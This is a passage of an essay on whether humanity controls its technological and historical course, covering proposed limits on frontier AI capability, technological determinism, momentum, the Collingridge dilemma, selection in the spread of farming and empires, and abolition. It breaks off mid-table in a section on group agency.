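Under Altman and Brockman's November proposal, AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They argue that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind, which is the same reasoning the ten countries used. But as Constantin noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they did not say where the first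 limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to companies that didn't. The proposal therefore lacks the monitoring and penalties that Ostrom found in arrangements that last.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed measuring a model's intelligence by its perplexity, a score of how well it predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. He also published OpenAI's own scores. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki admits that this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but judges that the need for shared safety measures matters more. This is a small example of Fearon's problem of private information, which OpenAI partly solved by disclosing scores it had kept secret.

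Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's equivalent figures and said he was eager to work on shared measures. But he wrote that perplexity has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It doesn't account for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. A company that reached the limit on pretraining could put its effort into reinforcement learning instead, which Kaplan thinks might be more dangerous.

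An agreement that limits one thing tends to move competition to whatever it leaves out. In his own figures, reported in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining score, but Anthropic's index of capability puts them at 127 and 142.5. Scores from different companies can't be compared, because each company tests its models on its own private code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, a separate analysis of models that anyone can download, Ivanov estimated that models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best downloadable models. If that holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

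Outside inspection would make any limit more credible. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed independent evaluators in the company, with about as much access as its own risk assessors have. They would verify its safety practices and report incidents. That would supply some of the monitoring, but the evaluators could not necessarily punish a broken promise. The Rupture Brief reports that on 7 December Pachocki went further than he had in his earlier essay, saying in an interview, "We must establish a stopping point." The companies had still not agreed on one.

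AI companies' own statements suggest that at least some of them want to build the technology and are not simply trapped in a race. Altman and Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". In an earlier post on governing superintelligence, OpenAI's first reason for building the technology was that it would lead to a much better world. People who want the technology and disagree only about how fast to build it are in a different position from countries that would all prefer clean air. To the extent that the companies are building AI because they want it built, they chose this outcome, even if humanity as a whole did not.

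It is also unclear which kind of trap the companies are in. If each would slow down once it was sure that the others would, they resemble the citizens with the electric shocks, and a trustworthy assurance might be enough. But they resemble the ten countries if each would use its rivals' pause to get ahead, and then only penalties will help. Public statements can't settle this, because a leader who meant to race would also benefit from calling for a slowdown. A company would reveal more by signing an agreement, with outside inspectors and a heavy penalty, that took effect as soon as its main rivals signed too.

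Even that might not be enough if the agreement covered only a few American companies. In a statement on AI policy, OpenAI calls for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, and in the same passage predicts that models from around the world, including freely available ones, will increasingly approach the capabilities of today's best. Four companies that slow down might be overtaken, whereas four countries that clean up their factories still gain 0.2 each while six others go on polluting.

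## Does technology develop regardless of what people want?

Competition can push people into building things they would rather not build. Technological determinism makes the stronger claim that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. If this is right, humanity could have solved all its coordination problems and still had little control over the inventions that transformed it.

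Writers use the term "technological determinism" for at least three claims, which need different evidence. The first is that inventions come in a fixed order. The second is that people end up using the most efficient method available, whatever else they value. The third is that large technical systems gain momentum as they grow, which makes them harder to redirect.

### A fixed order of inventions

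The economist Heilbroner (1967) argued in *Do Machines Make History?* that technology follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance". In his view, nobody could have built a steam mill before mastering the hand mill, or a nuclear power station before living with electricity.

His best evidence is that inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time. In 1886, for example, Charles Hall in Ohio and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to extract aluminium with an electric current. In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases. These coincidences would be rare if each invention depended on one person's genius. They make more sense if earlier work had put the next step within reach of any competent person looking for it.

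Heilbroner also observed that technology rarely leaps ahead. In 1700, for example, nobody was trying to get power from the atom. He thought scientists could predict technology's general course decades ahead. That is weaker evidence, and he himself cites a catalogue of failed predictions.

He explained the order by two constraints. People can't apply knowledge they don't have, and they can't build what their industries can't make. Hero of Alexandria described a small steam engine in antiquity, but a useful one needed large iron cylinders with closely fitting pistons, which James Watt and Matthew Boulton still struggled to get in the eighteenth century. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that AI faced a similar constraint. Researchers had key ideas about training neural networks long before computers were cheap enough to make them useful. Once they were,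 any PhD student could experiment, so somebody would probably have soon found those ideas if nobody already had.

Technologies follow a fixed order more closely when they are first invented than when whole societies adopt them. Many people in Africa got a mobile phone without ever having had a landline. A fixed order also doesn't determine whether people take the next step, how fast they take it, or what they use it for. Heilbroner's own example is making goods from interchangeable parts. France and England both tried this early, but it became established in America, where the government supported it and labour was expensive.

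Heilbroner concluded that determinism was a problem of a particular period, when markets spread new machines automatically and the means of guiding technology were "still rudimentary". He expected the problem to last until the public had far more control over technology than it had in 1967. He therefore thought such control was possible, which is consistent with the historical version of the no-control objection but contradicts the conceptual one.

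### The most efficient method

The French thinker Jacques Ellul made a more sweeping claim in *The Technological Society* (1954). He used "technique" to mean any method that people adopt for its efficiency, including bureaucracy and advertising as well as machines. He argued that once people can measure which method works best, they no longer really choose but only register the result, just as nobody chooses whether four is larger than three.

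Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, developed the idea in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), though he did not think machines had wills of their own. He argued that people adjust their goals to suit the tools they have. For example, a school might introduce a test to find out what its pupils have learned and end up teaching whatever the test can measure. Winner also argued that technologies require things of their surroundings. Cars need roads, fuel and traffic police, and someone who chooses a car may not have meant to choose those too.

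Ellul's claim is flawed because no method is the most efficient until someone decides what to measure. *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (Hughes, 1991) describes how Robert Fulton ran successful steamboats on the Hudson and tried to run similar ones on the Mississippi. His boats had narrow, deep hulls and engines that used little fuel. By 1818 local builders had beaten him with broad, shallow boats whose engines burned more wood but were lighter, had more reserve power for strong currents, and did not clog with mud. Fulton's boats were more fuel-efficient, but fuel efficiency was the wrong measure on a shallow river with cheap wood on its banks.

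That measure came from the river, but people can also choose one. Hughes, a historian of technology, describes how the engineer Charles Stark Draper's laboratory made missile guidance as accurate as it could, while other laboratories prioritized reliability and cost. Ellul could reply that one method still wins once the measure is settled. That is often true, but it leaves open who or what settles the measure.

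### The bicycle

The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker argued that social groups determine how technology develops. In their approach, called the social construction of technology, a new device has many possible forms, and groups with different interests compete over which one survives.

Their best-known case is the bicycle. In the 1870s the typical machine had a huge front wheel under the rider. Young sportsmen liked it because it was fast and a little dangerous. Older men wanted something they would not fall off, and so did women, who were expected to wear long skirts. Makers offered each group different solutions, and as Hughes notes, people at the time could not tell which would last. When the air-filled tyre appeared, its selling point was reduced vibration, but vibration did not bother the sportsmen. They laughed at the tyre until riders who used it began to win races. By the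 end of the 1890s, the low bicycle with two similar wheels and air-filled tyres was standard.

This is good evidence against a single best design, and so is some of Heilbroner's own evidence. He quotes a count of 21 basically different ways to fly to show that inventions arrive in clusters, but the count also shows that people had several ways to fly. The races, however, support Ellul, because a sportsman who wanted to win had to use the faster tyre, whatever he thought of it.

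The bicycle is also weak evidence that humanity controls technology. Pinch and Bijker show that people influenced its design, but none of the competing groups set out to produce the modern bicycle, and nobody chose it on behalf of them all.

### The sea and the fishing boats

Edward Lee, the engineer who believes that humanity never had control, came to a similar view through his own work. For most of his career he regarded his software as purely his own creation. In *Are We Losing Control?* he compares this to taking credit for a bag of groceries when farmers, car makers and shopkeepers did nearly all the work. He calls the mistake "digital creationism", the belief that somebody deliberately chose every feature of a technology.

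Lee's alternative comes from the French philosopher Alain, who wrote about fishing boats in Brittany. Builders copy existing boats, but a very badly made boat sinks after a voyage or two, so nobody copies it. Alain concluded that the sea shapes the boats, because it determines which ones survive. In Lee's version, engineers supply the mutations, and users and their culture decide which of them spread. He suggests that teenagers may have done more than software engineers to shape Facebook. The technology then changes its users, which leads them to change it further.

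Lee therefore expects rules that only restrain designers to disappoint. He thinks privacy laws have done so because people click through the pop-ups and give their data away. He would also try to change how people use technology, through education, incentives and penalties. He believes such nudges are probably the best anyone can hope for, because each change alters the conditions for the next.

But engineers' design changes, unlike genetic mutations, are guided by foresight. Dafoe points out that aircraft designers tested their ideas in wind tunnels first, rather than building one plane after another to see which crashed. Hughes likewise cites research showing that wing designers gradually moved from trial and error to a theory they could use in advance.

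People can also change the conditions under which designs survive, which Breton fishermen could not do with the sea. A harbour authority that turns away unsafe boats affects which boats the builders copy. Lee calls this nudging, and it counts as control by Chin and colleagues' definition if it reliably produces the result people intended. Lee's evidence that nudging is unreliable comes mainly from digital technology. Governments have had more success in removing lead from petrol and getting seat belts installed in cars.

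Lee's argument is stronger against the idea that people steer technology with foresight. A builder may know that a new boat will float and catch more fish, but not know what will happen to the fish once every village has such a boat.

### When rivals force the choice

In a 2015 paper, *On Technological Determinism*, Dafoe asked when each side is right and found that the answer depends heavily on scale. Scholars who study a single laboratory or invention see people arguing and making decisions, so they tend to conclude that people are in charge. Those who study centuries see long, steady trends that no decision seems to explain. Dafoe thinks both can be right. He compares the determinists to someone who noticed that the tide rises when the Moon is overhead, before anyone knew how the Moon could move water. That person would have found a real pattern but would still need to explain it.

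Dafoe's explanation is military and economic competition. Opponents of determinism often say that a new technology merely opens a door. Dafoe answers that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". If one group uses an invention to become richer or stronger, the groups that ignored it must eventually copy that group or lose land, customers or people to it. A historian who studies one workshop may never see this pressure, because wars are rare. But people anticipate it and often adopt a weapon or a machine before anyone attacks them.

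On this account, people have most freedom over short periods, in matters that give nobody an advantage, and in places that rivals can't easily reach. Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about 250 years. They brought gunmaking under central control and kept most foreigners out. Dafoe exaggerates in saying that Japan lost the technology of firearms, since gunsmiths went on making old-fashioned matchlocks, but Japan did fall far behind. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships, demonstrated his cannons and promised to return with more ships. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn all it could from Western industry.

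In a second case, the pressure was more economic than military. Early in the twentieth century, greater London had 65 electrical utilities supplying power at ten different frequencies. Hughes traces this to laws that kept supply within local government boundaries so that parishes and counties could regulate it. Chicago had a single system and much cheaper power. Parliament ordered a national grid in 1926, and most of it was working by the mid-1930s. War was therefore less important than Dafoe suggests when he says Britain kept its local systems until the Second World War made the cost excessive. The example still shows a country giving up an arrangement it valued because of the expense.

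Both cases concern one country under pressure from others. Humanity as a whole has no outside rival to force it to modernise. So if Dafoe's mechanism is right, technology advances against people's wishes because they fail to coordinate. The main competitors could in principle stop that advance by agreement, which would not be true if technology had a logic of its own.

Critics worry that talk of inevitability makes people give up. Dotson (2015) notes that scholars have long recognised an antidemocratic slant in technological determinism. A company that says its product is coming anyway is also excusing itself for building it. Dafoe replies that people who want to change history need an accurate idea of where it is hard to change, or they will waste their effort. Both points seem right, and they are compatible as long as people don't assume that a technology is impossible to stop because it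 is hard to stop.

### Reactors that countries chose not to use

Civilian nuclear power is a good test because many countries restrict it at an economic cost, even though no treaty requires them to. Assadi points out that part of this cost comes from burning fossil fuels instead, which makes people ill, raising healthcare spending and reducing the hours they can work.

High construction costs partly explain these countries' decisions, but they don't explain why some gave up reactors they had already paid for. In 1978 Austrians voted by a margin of about one percentage point not to switch on a completed power station at Zwentendorf. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, soon after losing most of its supply of Russian gas.

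These decisions refute the strong form of Ellul's claim, since voters and governments turned down a useful technology for reasons of their own. They fit Dafoe's account better. Austria and Germany are rich, have friendly neighbours and can import electricity, so they could manage without nuclear power. Some countries have also changed their minds as the drawbacks of giving it up grew. In 2025, Belgium repealed its plan to phase out nuclear power.

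Countries can also hold back a technology without coordinating, just as they can race to develop one. If a country replaces its nuclear reactors with coal plants, some of the smoke reaches its neighbours and the carbon dioxide spreads around the world.

### Momentum

Hughes developed the idea of technological momentum in a 1969 article about the German chemical industry. The firm BASF had learned to make ammonia by hydrogenation (combining a substance with hydrogen) at high pressure. During the First World War, Germany needed ammonia for explosives, and BASF built a huge plant at Leuna. After the war, the company had expensive equipment and specialists whose skills were of little use elsewhere. It looked for other things to hydrogenate, first making methanol and then turning to petrol from coal. The chemist Friedrich Bergius had invented a way to turn coal into liquid fuel and developed it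 between 1910 and 1925, as Stranges recounts in *Germany’s Synthetic Fuel Industry 1927-45*.

In 1925 BASF became part of the chemical giant I.G. Farben. According to HKW's *The Magnifying Glass*, the petrol project nearly failed because of its enormous cost. The Nazis had attacked the company and denounced its head, Carl Bosch, as a liberal, but in 1933 I.G. Farben made an agreement with the new Nazi government in the hope of guaranteed sales. Hughes argued that the company's commitment to hydrogenation helps explain this agreement. The resulting plants "kept Germany fighting" in the next war, as Science History Institute's *Not Counting Chemistry* puts it.

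Some of this momentum is rational. Suppose each unit of power from an old kind of plant costs 30 for construction and 60 for operation, while a new kind costs 30 and 50. Anyone starting from nothing would choose the new kind, at 80 per unit rather than 90. But the owner of an old plant has already paid for its construction, so keeping it costs 60 per unit and replacing it costs 80. The owner therefore keeps it until it wears out, then chooses the new kind because building another old one would again cost 90 per unit rather than 80.

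A whole system is harder to replace than a single plant because its parts wear out at different times. A city that wanted to do without cars would have to change its roads, suburbs, garages and residents' habits, which are never all due for replacement in the same year. Many people also have jobs that depend on the system and will vote or lobby to keep it.

Hughes did not think any part of this process was beyond human control. Fandom's *The Social Construction of Facts and Artifacts* quotes him as saying that large systems "do not become autonomous; they acquire momentum", mostly from the people and organisations with an interest in them. The petrol project supports his view, because its momentum had almost run out when a government that wanted fuel for its own purposes decided to fund the project.

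Simon Fraser University's *Momentum* takes a bleaker view. It links momentum to path dependence, in which an early choice cancels "all second chances" for the rejected alternative. Its examples include the power industry, which stuck to huge central generators even as small-scale solar power was becoming efficient. But solar power has since spread around the world, and electric cars, which lost out to petrol early in the twentieth century, got a second chance about a hundred years later. Sovacool, Lovell and Ting's *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline* accordingly adds later phases to Hughes's account, in which people reorganise or fight over a mature system, or the system shrinks.

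Dafoe suspects that many claims of path dependence are exaggerated, since the winning technology was often more practical and an early push for its rival would have made little difference. If so, people had less choice at the start than the idea of momentum implies.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Momentum would matter less if people knew at the start what a technology would do, but David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that they usually don't. In what is called the Collingridge dilemma, people could easily change a technology while it is new but can't foresee why they should. By the time its harms are plain, it is so much a part of the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of an early British royal commission that thought the most serious problem with motor cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Dust was a real nuisance,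 and engineers dealt with it, but the commissioners had no way of knowing what cars would do to cities.

Collingridge advised people to keep some control over technology by preferring kinds they can correct cheaply, such as many small power stations instead of a few giant ones that take a decade to build. Dafoe similarly advises asking, before any large investment, whether it will make other paths harder to take later. People can also prepare for harms that are easy to predict. They could have known that fast vehicles would crash without foreseeing suburbs, and Dafoe notes that someone could have invented the seat belt before the car. He is less hopeful about choosing between whole technological paths, because that requires finding two that would both work and predicting where each one leads.

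Momentum is therefore better evidence that people's control over a technology shrinks with time than that they never had any. Austria could still refuse to use a finished reactor, and I.G. Farben could have written off its petrol plants in 1932. Changing course gets harder over time, but it becomes easier again when equipment wears out or a better alternative appears. When harms take decades to show, though, the easiest time to act may pass before anyone has a reason to.

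## Is long-run history explained by selection and material conditions or by choice?

The rise of farming, states and empires changed human life more than any single machine has. Many scholars explain these changes with little reference to what anyone decided. Some point to how people make a living, some to geography, and some to competition that only certain societies survive.

### Production, geography and selection

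Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels explained history mainly by changes in production. In the preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859), Marx argued that the way people produce what they need shapes their laws, politics and ideas. As tools and skills improve, he argued, the old rules of ownership start to hold production back, and a period of revolution begins. On this account, guild monopolies fell because they obstructed trade and factories, not because anyone refuted the ideas behind them.

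Engels granted that people pursue their own aims. In an 1890 letter, he wrote that these aims obstruct one another, and "what emerges is something that no one willed". But he expected people to start consciously making their own history once socialism had replaced capitalism. He therefore held the historical version of the no-control claim and rejected the conceptual one.

The American anthropologist Marvin Harris added population to the explanation. In *Cannibals and Kings* (1977) he argued that growing populations work their land harder until they deplete it, and must then find a new way to produce food or live worse. He doubted that moral choice had greatly affected the direction of social evolution so far. He also explained customs by material needs. Indian farmers need cows to breed the oxen that pull their ploughs, so a family that eats its cow in a drought can't plough when the rain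 returns. Harris thought this was why Hindus came to treat cattle as sacred. But a custom can be useful without existing for that reason, and one well-chosen example isn't enough to establish the cause.

In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), Jared Diamond used geography to explain why Europeans conquered the Americas and not the reverse. Of 148 large wild mammals that people might have domesticated, they succeeded with only 14 before the twentieth century, and 13 of those came from Eurasia. Eurasia stretches from east to west, so crops could spread across it without meeting a very different climate. Its farmers had an early start, dense populations and some resistance to diseases that came from livestock. Nobody chose where the animals lived or how the continent was shaped, but Diamond left room for decisions within these limits. A struggle at the Chinese court ended China's great ocean voyages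 in the fifteenth century, whereas Columbus, turned down by one European ruler, could ask another.

Selection can work wherever societies differ, pass on their ways of life, and spread at different rates, even if the rates differ only slightly. Suppose 1% of people farm, everyone raises their children to live as they do, and the farming population grows 0.1% a year faster than the foraging one. Farmers will make up about 60% of humanity after 5,000 years and over 99% after 10,000, even if no forager ever wants to farm.

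A practice can also spread even if it harms the individuals who follow it. A soldier who fights is more likely to die than one who runs away, but an army whose soldiers all run away loses. The theory of cultural multilevel selection applies this reasoning to whole societies. Peter Turchin, an ecologist who turned to history, defends the theory in *The Great Holocene Transformation* (2025). According to the Complexity Science Hub's summary, competition pushed societies to grow and to develop institutions that let more people cooperate, and it produced both oppression and gains in welfare.

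### How farming spread

People domesticated plants and animals independently in about a dozen regions after the last Ice Age, according to *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*. These separate origins suggest that shared conditions mattered more than any one person's idea.

Diamond estimated that a given area of land could feed ten to a hundred times as many farmers as foragers. Settled mothers could also have children closer together, because they did not have to carry toddlers from camp to camp. Ancient DNA shows that farmers from Anatolia began moving into Europe around 6500 BCE, and that newcomers almost entirely replaced Britain's foragers after farming reached the island around 4000 BCE. In the Middle East, by contrast, several distinct groups of foragers became farmers themselves. Around the western Baltic, foragers lived near farmers for about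 a thousand years before farming took over.

Early farming seems to have increased populations while making people less healthy. In a 1987 essay, Diamond reported that men in Greece and Turkey averaged about 175 centimetres at the end of the Ice Age but only 160 by 3000 BCE. At Dickson Mounds in Illinois, people who had taken up maize had three times as many bone lesions from infection as the foragers before them. Life expectancy at birth there fell from about 26 years to 19.

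Anthropologists have since warned that skeletons can be misleading. A growing population has more children, so more of its graves hold children, which lowers the average age at death even if nobody's risk has changed. Lesions take time to form, so they may belong to people who survived an infection that killed others quickly. The fall in height is harder to dismiss, although migration may explain part of it.

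Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because no one chose it. Many people chose to plant fields, but nobody chose the overall result. A family that planted more grain may have eaten better that year, while the population growth that followed left its descendants worse off.

Assadi's assumption that most people would have rejected farming is less certain. Nobody knows what foragers wanted for their descendants, and someone who could foresee antibiotics might have accepted farming.

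### Part-time farmers

Archaeologists have long described the start of farming as a revolution, which *The socioeconomic dynamics of settling down* (2025) traces to the beginnings of the discipline. The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow attacked this description in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021). They point out that in the Fertile Crescent about 3,000 years passed between the first cultivation of wild cereals and full domestication, although experiments suggest that determined growers could have domesticated them in a couple of centuries at most. They infer that people farmed as a sideline and remained free to stop. Some did, including the communities that the builders of Stonehenge came from, which had largely given up cereals for hazelnuts but kept their cattle and pigs.

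People made real choices about farming for a very long time. But giving it up was easiest while there was wild land to live on, and that land shrank as farmers multiplied. Farming could spread by selection, even if slowly and not everywhere, as long as the communities that kept farming usually outgrew those that didn't.

Critics objected to Graeber and Wengrow's use of evidence. *Special Issue Introduction* (Hoyer, 2022) describes a heated exchange over their treatment of the history of ideas and their "cherry-picked" examples. The archaeologist Gary Feinman thinks they inverted an old story by imagining a free and equal past that ended when large, coercive states took over. In *Historical Rhymes*, Feinman (2022) agrees with them that history doesn't follow a straight line, but sees a broad trend towards larger institutions, with many reversals.

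Graeber and Wengrow have stronger evidence for denying that large societies must be autocratic. In *The distribution of power and inclusiveness across deep time*, Feinman, Stasavage and colleagues (2026) scored 40 cases from 31 societies for how widely they shared power. They used 27 indicators that archaeologists can often recover without written records, such as whether a city had a palace or an open square where crowds could gather. Population was at best weakly related to autocracy. The strongest predictor was how governments funded themselves, and societies were more autocratic where rulers drew on external resources. The sample is small, and the team chose cases its members knew, mostly in Europe, Asia and North America. If the result holds, competition may push societies to grow without determining how widely they share power. The result could still partly support Marx, since a government's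 source of income is a material condition.

### A model of where empires arose

Verbal theories of history are hard to test because they rarely make precise predictions. In *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (2013), Turchin, Currie and colleagues built a simulation that does. They divided Africa, Europe and Asia into squares 100 kilometres across and began with an independent community in every square that had farming.

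Communities in the model can acquire "ultrasocial" traits, such as a professional bureaucracy or a willingness to trust strangers. These traits help large societies hold together but are a burden to maintain, so a community is much more likely to lose one than to gain one. If 1 in 1,000 communities without a trait gained it each year, and 19 in 1,000 of those with it lost it, only 5% would have it in the long run.

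War can raise that share. A state's strength grows with its size and its ultrasocial traits, and an attack's chance of success is the attacker's strength minus the defender's, divided by their sum. An attacker with a strength of 30 therefore has a 50% chance against a defender with 10, and an attacker that isn't stronger always fails. The winner takes a square and is more likely to impose its own traits there if it has advanced weapons. In the model, these weapons move outwards from land beside the Eurasian steppe, whose horse-riding nomads helped to spread chariots and cavalry.

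The team compared the results with maps of large states between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE. They then switched off parts of the model to see which mattered.

| Version of the model | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Full model | 65% |
| Mountains make no difference | 48% |
| Advanced weapons start in random places | 17% |
| Advanced weapons do not help winners impose their traits | 16% |

The model reproduces much of the pattern without including rulers who make plans. That is impressive, but Turchin and colleagues reported that it explained 65% of the variation under favourable settings, and about half or more under a broad range of others. Goods and ideas also crossed the steppe along with weapons, so a state's closeness to it does not prove that war made the state large.

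### Seventeen possible causes

*Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) compared the rival theories using Seshat, a databank in which researchers code what historians and archaeologists know about past societies. The study covered 373 societies in 35 regions between 9600 BCE and 1900 CE. The team measured each society's scale, the number of levels in its hierarchies and the sophistication of its government. They tested 17 possible causes, in more than 100,000 combinations, to see which best predicted these measures a century later.

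Farming and war won. Public works, trade, money, class divisions and belief in gods who punish wrongdoing added little or nothing consistent. For scale, the best equation was:

next century's scale = −0.24 + 1.2 × scale − 0.04 × scale² + 0.10 × crop yield + 0.00002 × years of farming + 0.16 × iron and cavalry

Scale combines population, territory and the size of the largest settlement, and each extra point means a tenfold increase. Yield is in tonnes per hectare. The last variable rises from 0 to 2 once a region has both iron and cavalry. For a region with a yield of 1 and 5,000 years of farming, scale in the equation settles at about 4.8 without iron and cavalry and 6.1 with them, a roughly twentyfold difference.

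The best models explained about 90% of the variation, but much of that came from including societies' own past, since a large society is usually still large a century later. Without that information, the models explained between 58% and 71%. Farming alone was not enough to produce a large state, since 23% of the regions where it was common by 500 BCE had not produced one by 1500.

These results depend on how researchers code the evidence, and an earlier Seshat study handled missing data badly. In 2019 a team that included several of Seshat's founders reported in *Nature* that societies became complex before they believed in moralising gods. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026), in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, recount why the team retracted the article in 2021. Beheim and colleagues had found that most of the relevant entries were missing and that the team had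 counted them as evidence of absence. Using only the observed data reversed the result. The 2022 study instead estimated missing values statistically, which avoids that error, but the estimates still rest on assumptions.

In *Cultural Adaptation and the Uneven Emergence of Large-Scale Cooperation*, the economist Oded Galor (2026) raises deeper doubts about the version of this analysis in Turchin's 2025 book. He points out that the book never measures cooperation directly, only things that may go with it, such as centralised government. Societies that war destroyed left fewer records, so the sample over-represents those that war strengthened. Peoples who already cooperated well may also have fought more often because they could raise armies, in which case cooperation caused war as well as resulting from it.

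Turchin and colleagues have a partial answer to the last point. Stateless people on the steppe north of the Black Sea invented mounted warfare, so large states can't have been responsible for its invention. But states still had to adopt it, and China put great effort into getting enough horses. Better organised states may have adopted it sooner.

Some cases fit badly. The Incas built a huge empire without horses, and the 2022 study suggests that llamas helped by carrying supplies. The historian Walter Scheidel admires the project, but he replies in *Toward a New Universal History?* (2026) that llamas do little to explain such a large and varied empire. *Cliodynamics and State Origins Theory*, another response to Turchin's book, compares the book's conclusions with other databases and argues that states formed in many ways.

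Even if the studies are right about war and farming, people still made choices. Kings chose to buy horses, and those facing the same threat made similar choices, which is partly why the results are predictable, though none of them chose a world of empires. The studies also concern the size and organisation of states, so they are much less informative about how people in those states treated one another.

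### The abolition of slavery

Garfinkel lists the spread of slavery among the things nobody decided, but abolition is one of the best cases for choice because people decided to abolish slavery.

The historian Eric Williams gave a materialist explanation in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), arguing that Britain turned against slavery as its slave colonies declined. Seymour Drescher disputed this in *Econocide* (1977), using trade figures to show that the colonies were still valuable and growing when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. Drescher gave much of the credit to a mass campaign, which collected about 390,000 signatures in 1792 alone. He also noted that the Netherlands, another rich commercial country, never had a comparable movement, so capitalism can't be the whole explanation.

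Many Britons had disapproved of slavery for decades but done little about it. In *Moral Capital* (2006), Christopher Leslie Brown argued that the American Revolution helped change this. Each side accused the other of hypocrisy over slavery, and opposing it became a way for Britons to show that their empire deserved respect. Brown thought a powerful antislavery campaign might never have formed if events had gone differently.

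The philosopher William MacAskill drew on these historians in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to argue that abolition was not inevitable and that a technologically advanced world could have kept slavery. This is easier to believe given that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union both ran industrial economies with millions of forced labourers.

However, evidence that history could have gone differently doesn't show that anyone controlled it. If abolition depended on a colonial war that nobody fought for that purpose, luck played a large part. The campaigners' actions are better evidence of control. They announced their goal in advance, lost a vote in Parliament in 1791, and kept changing their approach until they won. This meets the test for control, which requires a goal identified separately from the outcome and correction along the way.

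But they were not acting for humanity as a whole. In Haiti enslaved people won their freedom by revolution, and elsewhere abolition took decades longer. Competition also helped abolition spread. Britain could press other countries to give up the slave trade because it had the strongest navy, which it had built for other purposes.

### Choices that selection leaves alone

Assadi's other examples are constitutions and religions. Delegates at Philadelphia in 1787 gave every state an equal vote in the Senate to win over the small states. Wyoming still has as many senators as California, which has more than sixty times as many people. Christians still date Easter by rules that grew out of the Council of Nicaea in 325.

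These decisions have lasted partly because nobody gains much by reversing them. Whole religions, by contrast, may have succeeded because they were useful. Turchin and colleagues suggest that world religions helped early empires unite different peoples. If so, the date of Easter may have spread along with a religion that gave empires an advantage. People's choices may therefore survive best where they make little difference to competitive success.

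Selection can also spread a practice that people chose deliberately. It explains which practices spread but not where they came from, and a lawmaker or prophet, like an engineer, can propose something new for a reason. Amish communities, for example, decide together which technologies to allow, based on how each would affect family and community life. The Amish population has grown from about 5,000 in 1900 to about 400,000 now because they have large families and most of their children stay in the community.

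Whether such choices amount to control depends on how many ways of life can survive. If only one can, people who choose another will disappear and make no difference to the outcome. It also depends on how quickly selection acts. If a practice lowers a society's annual growth by 0.1 percentage points, the society's size relative to its rivals falls by less than 10% in a century, which a good harvest or a lucky war could offset. Its relative size takes about 700 years to fall by half.

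This would explain why Assadi finds deliberate choices shaping events over centuries, while the spread of farming over ten thousand years looks like selection. It also weakens farming as evidence for the no-control objection. That objection is meant to answer warnings about decades and centuries, and people may have more control over those periods than the history of farming suggests.

### An evolutionary future

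Assadi doubts that this freedom will last. He calls a future evolutionary if competition drives it in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. It must differ significantly and persistently from what the dominant actors would have chosen before the competition began. Such a future need not be bad. The farming world was an evolutionary future for the foragers who came before it, and many people alive today are glad it came about.

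Wealth and rapid technological change now hold selection back, but neither is sure to last. Assadi cites the saying that generals always fight the last war, a criticism that is fair only while each war differs from the one before.

Assadi worries that population growth could one day return people to subsistence. Falling birth rates seem to count against this, but groups that keep having large families will make up a growing share of the population as long as their children do the same. The Amish population doubles about every twenty years, and at that rate it would reach 8 billion in roughly three centuries. The Amish would run out of farmland long before then, which is the kind of limit Assadi has in mind.

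If invention ever stopped, whatever succeeded best at the final level of technology could remain dominant indefinitely.

Competition could also change what the people in charge want. Assadi's most speculative example is a world run by digital minds that can copy and modify themselves. The versions that worked hardest would multiply, and whatever else they had once valued might gradually disappear. In an extreme case that he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, they might even lose consciousness because it didn't help them compete. A world government, close coordination between states or very strong defences might each stop such a process. But if that happened late, competition would already have shaped the values of those who then got to choose.

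## Can humanity as a whole be an agent?

Competition and selection may explain why humanity has not chosen its course. According to the conceptual version of the no-control objection, humanity could not have chosen anything, because it is not an agent. Edward Lee assumed this, but philosophers have examined the question more closely, mostly to determine whether humanity can have moral duties, such as a duty to end poverty.

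### What turns a group into an agent

An agent forms beliefs and aims and acts on them. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups do this. *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations* (Schwenkenbecher 2013) summarises their conditions for group agency: the group must represent the world, have goals, be rational, act on the world, and do all this reliably. A company meets these conditions through its organization. Its board votes on a plan, its managers carry it out, and its accountants report whether it worked. States and armies also count as agents, but mobs and supermarket queues do not.

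A group cannot always form its beliefs simply by voting. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit shows why, using an example from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Three judges must decide whether to grant a retrial. The law requires one if the first court used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced the appellant to confess.

| | Inadmissible evidence? | Forced confession? | Retrial? |
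|---|---|---|---|
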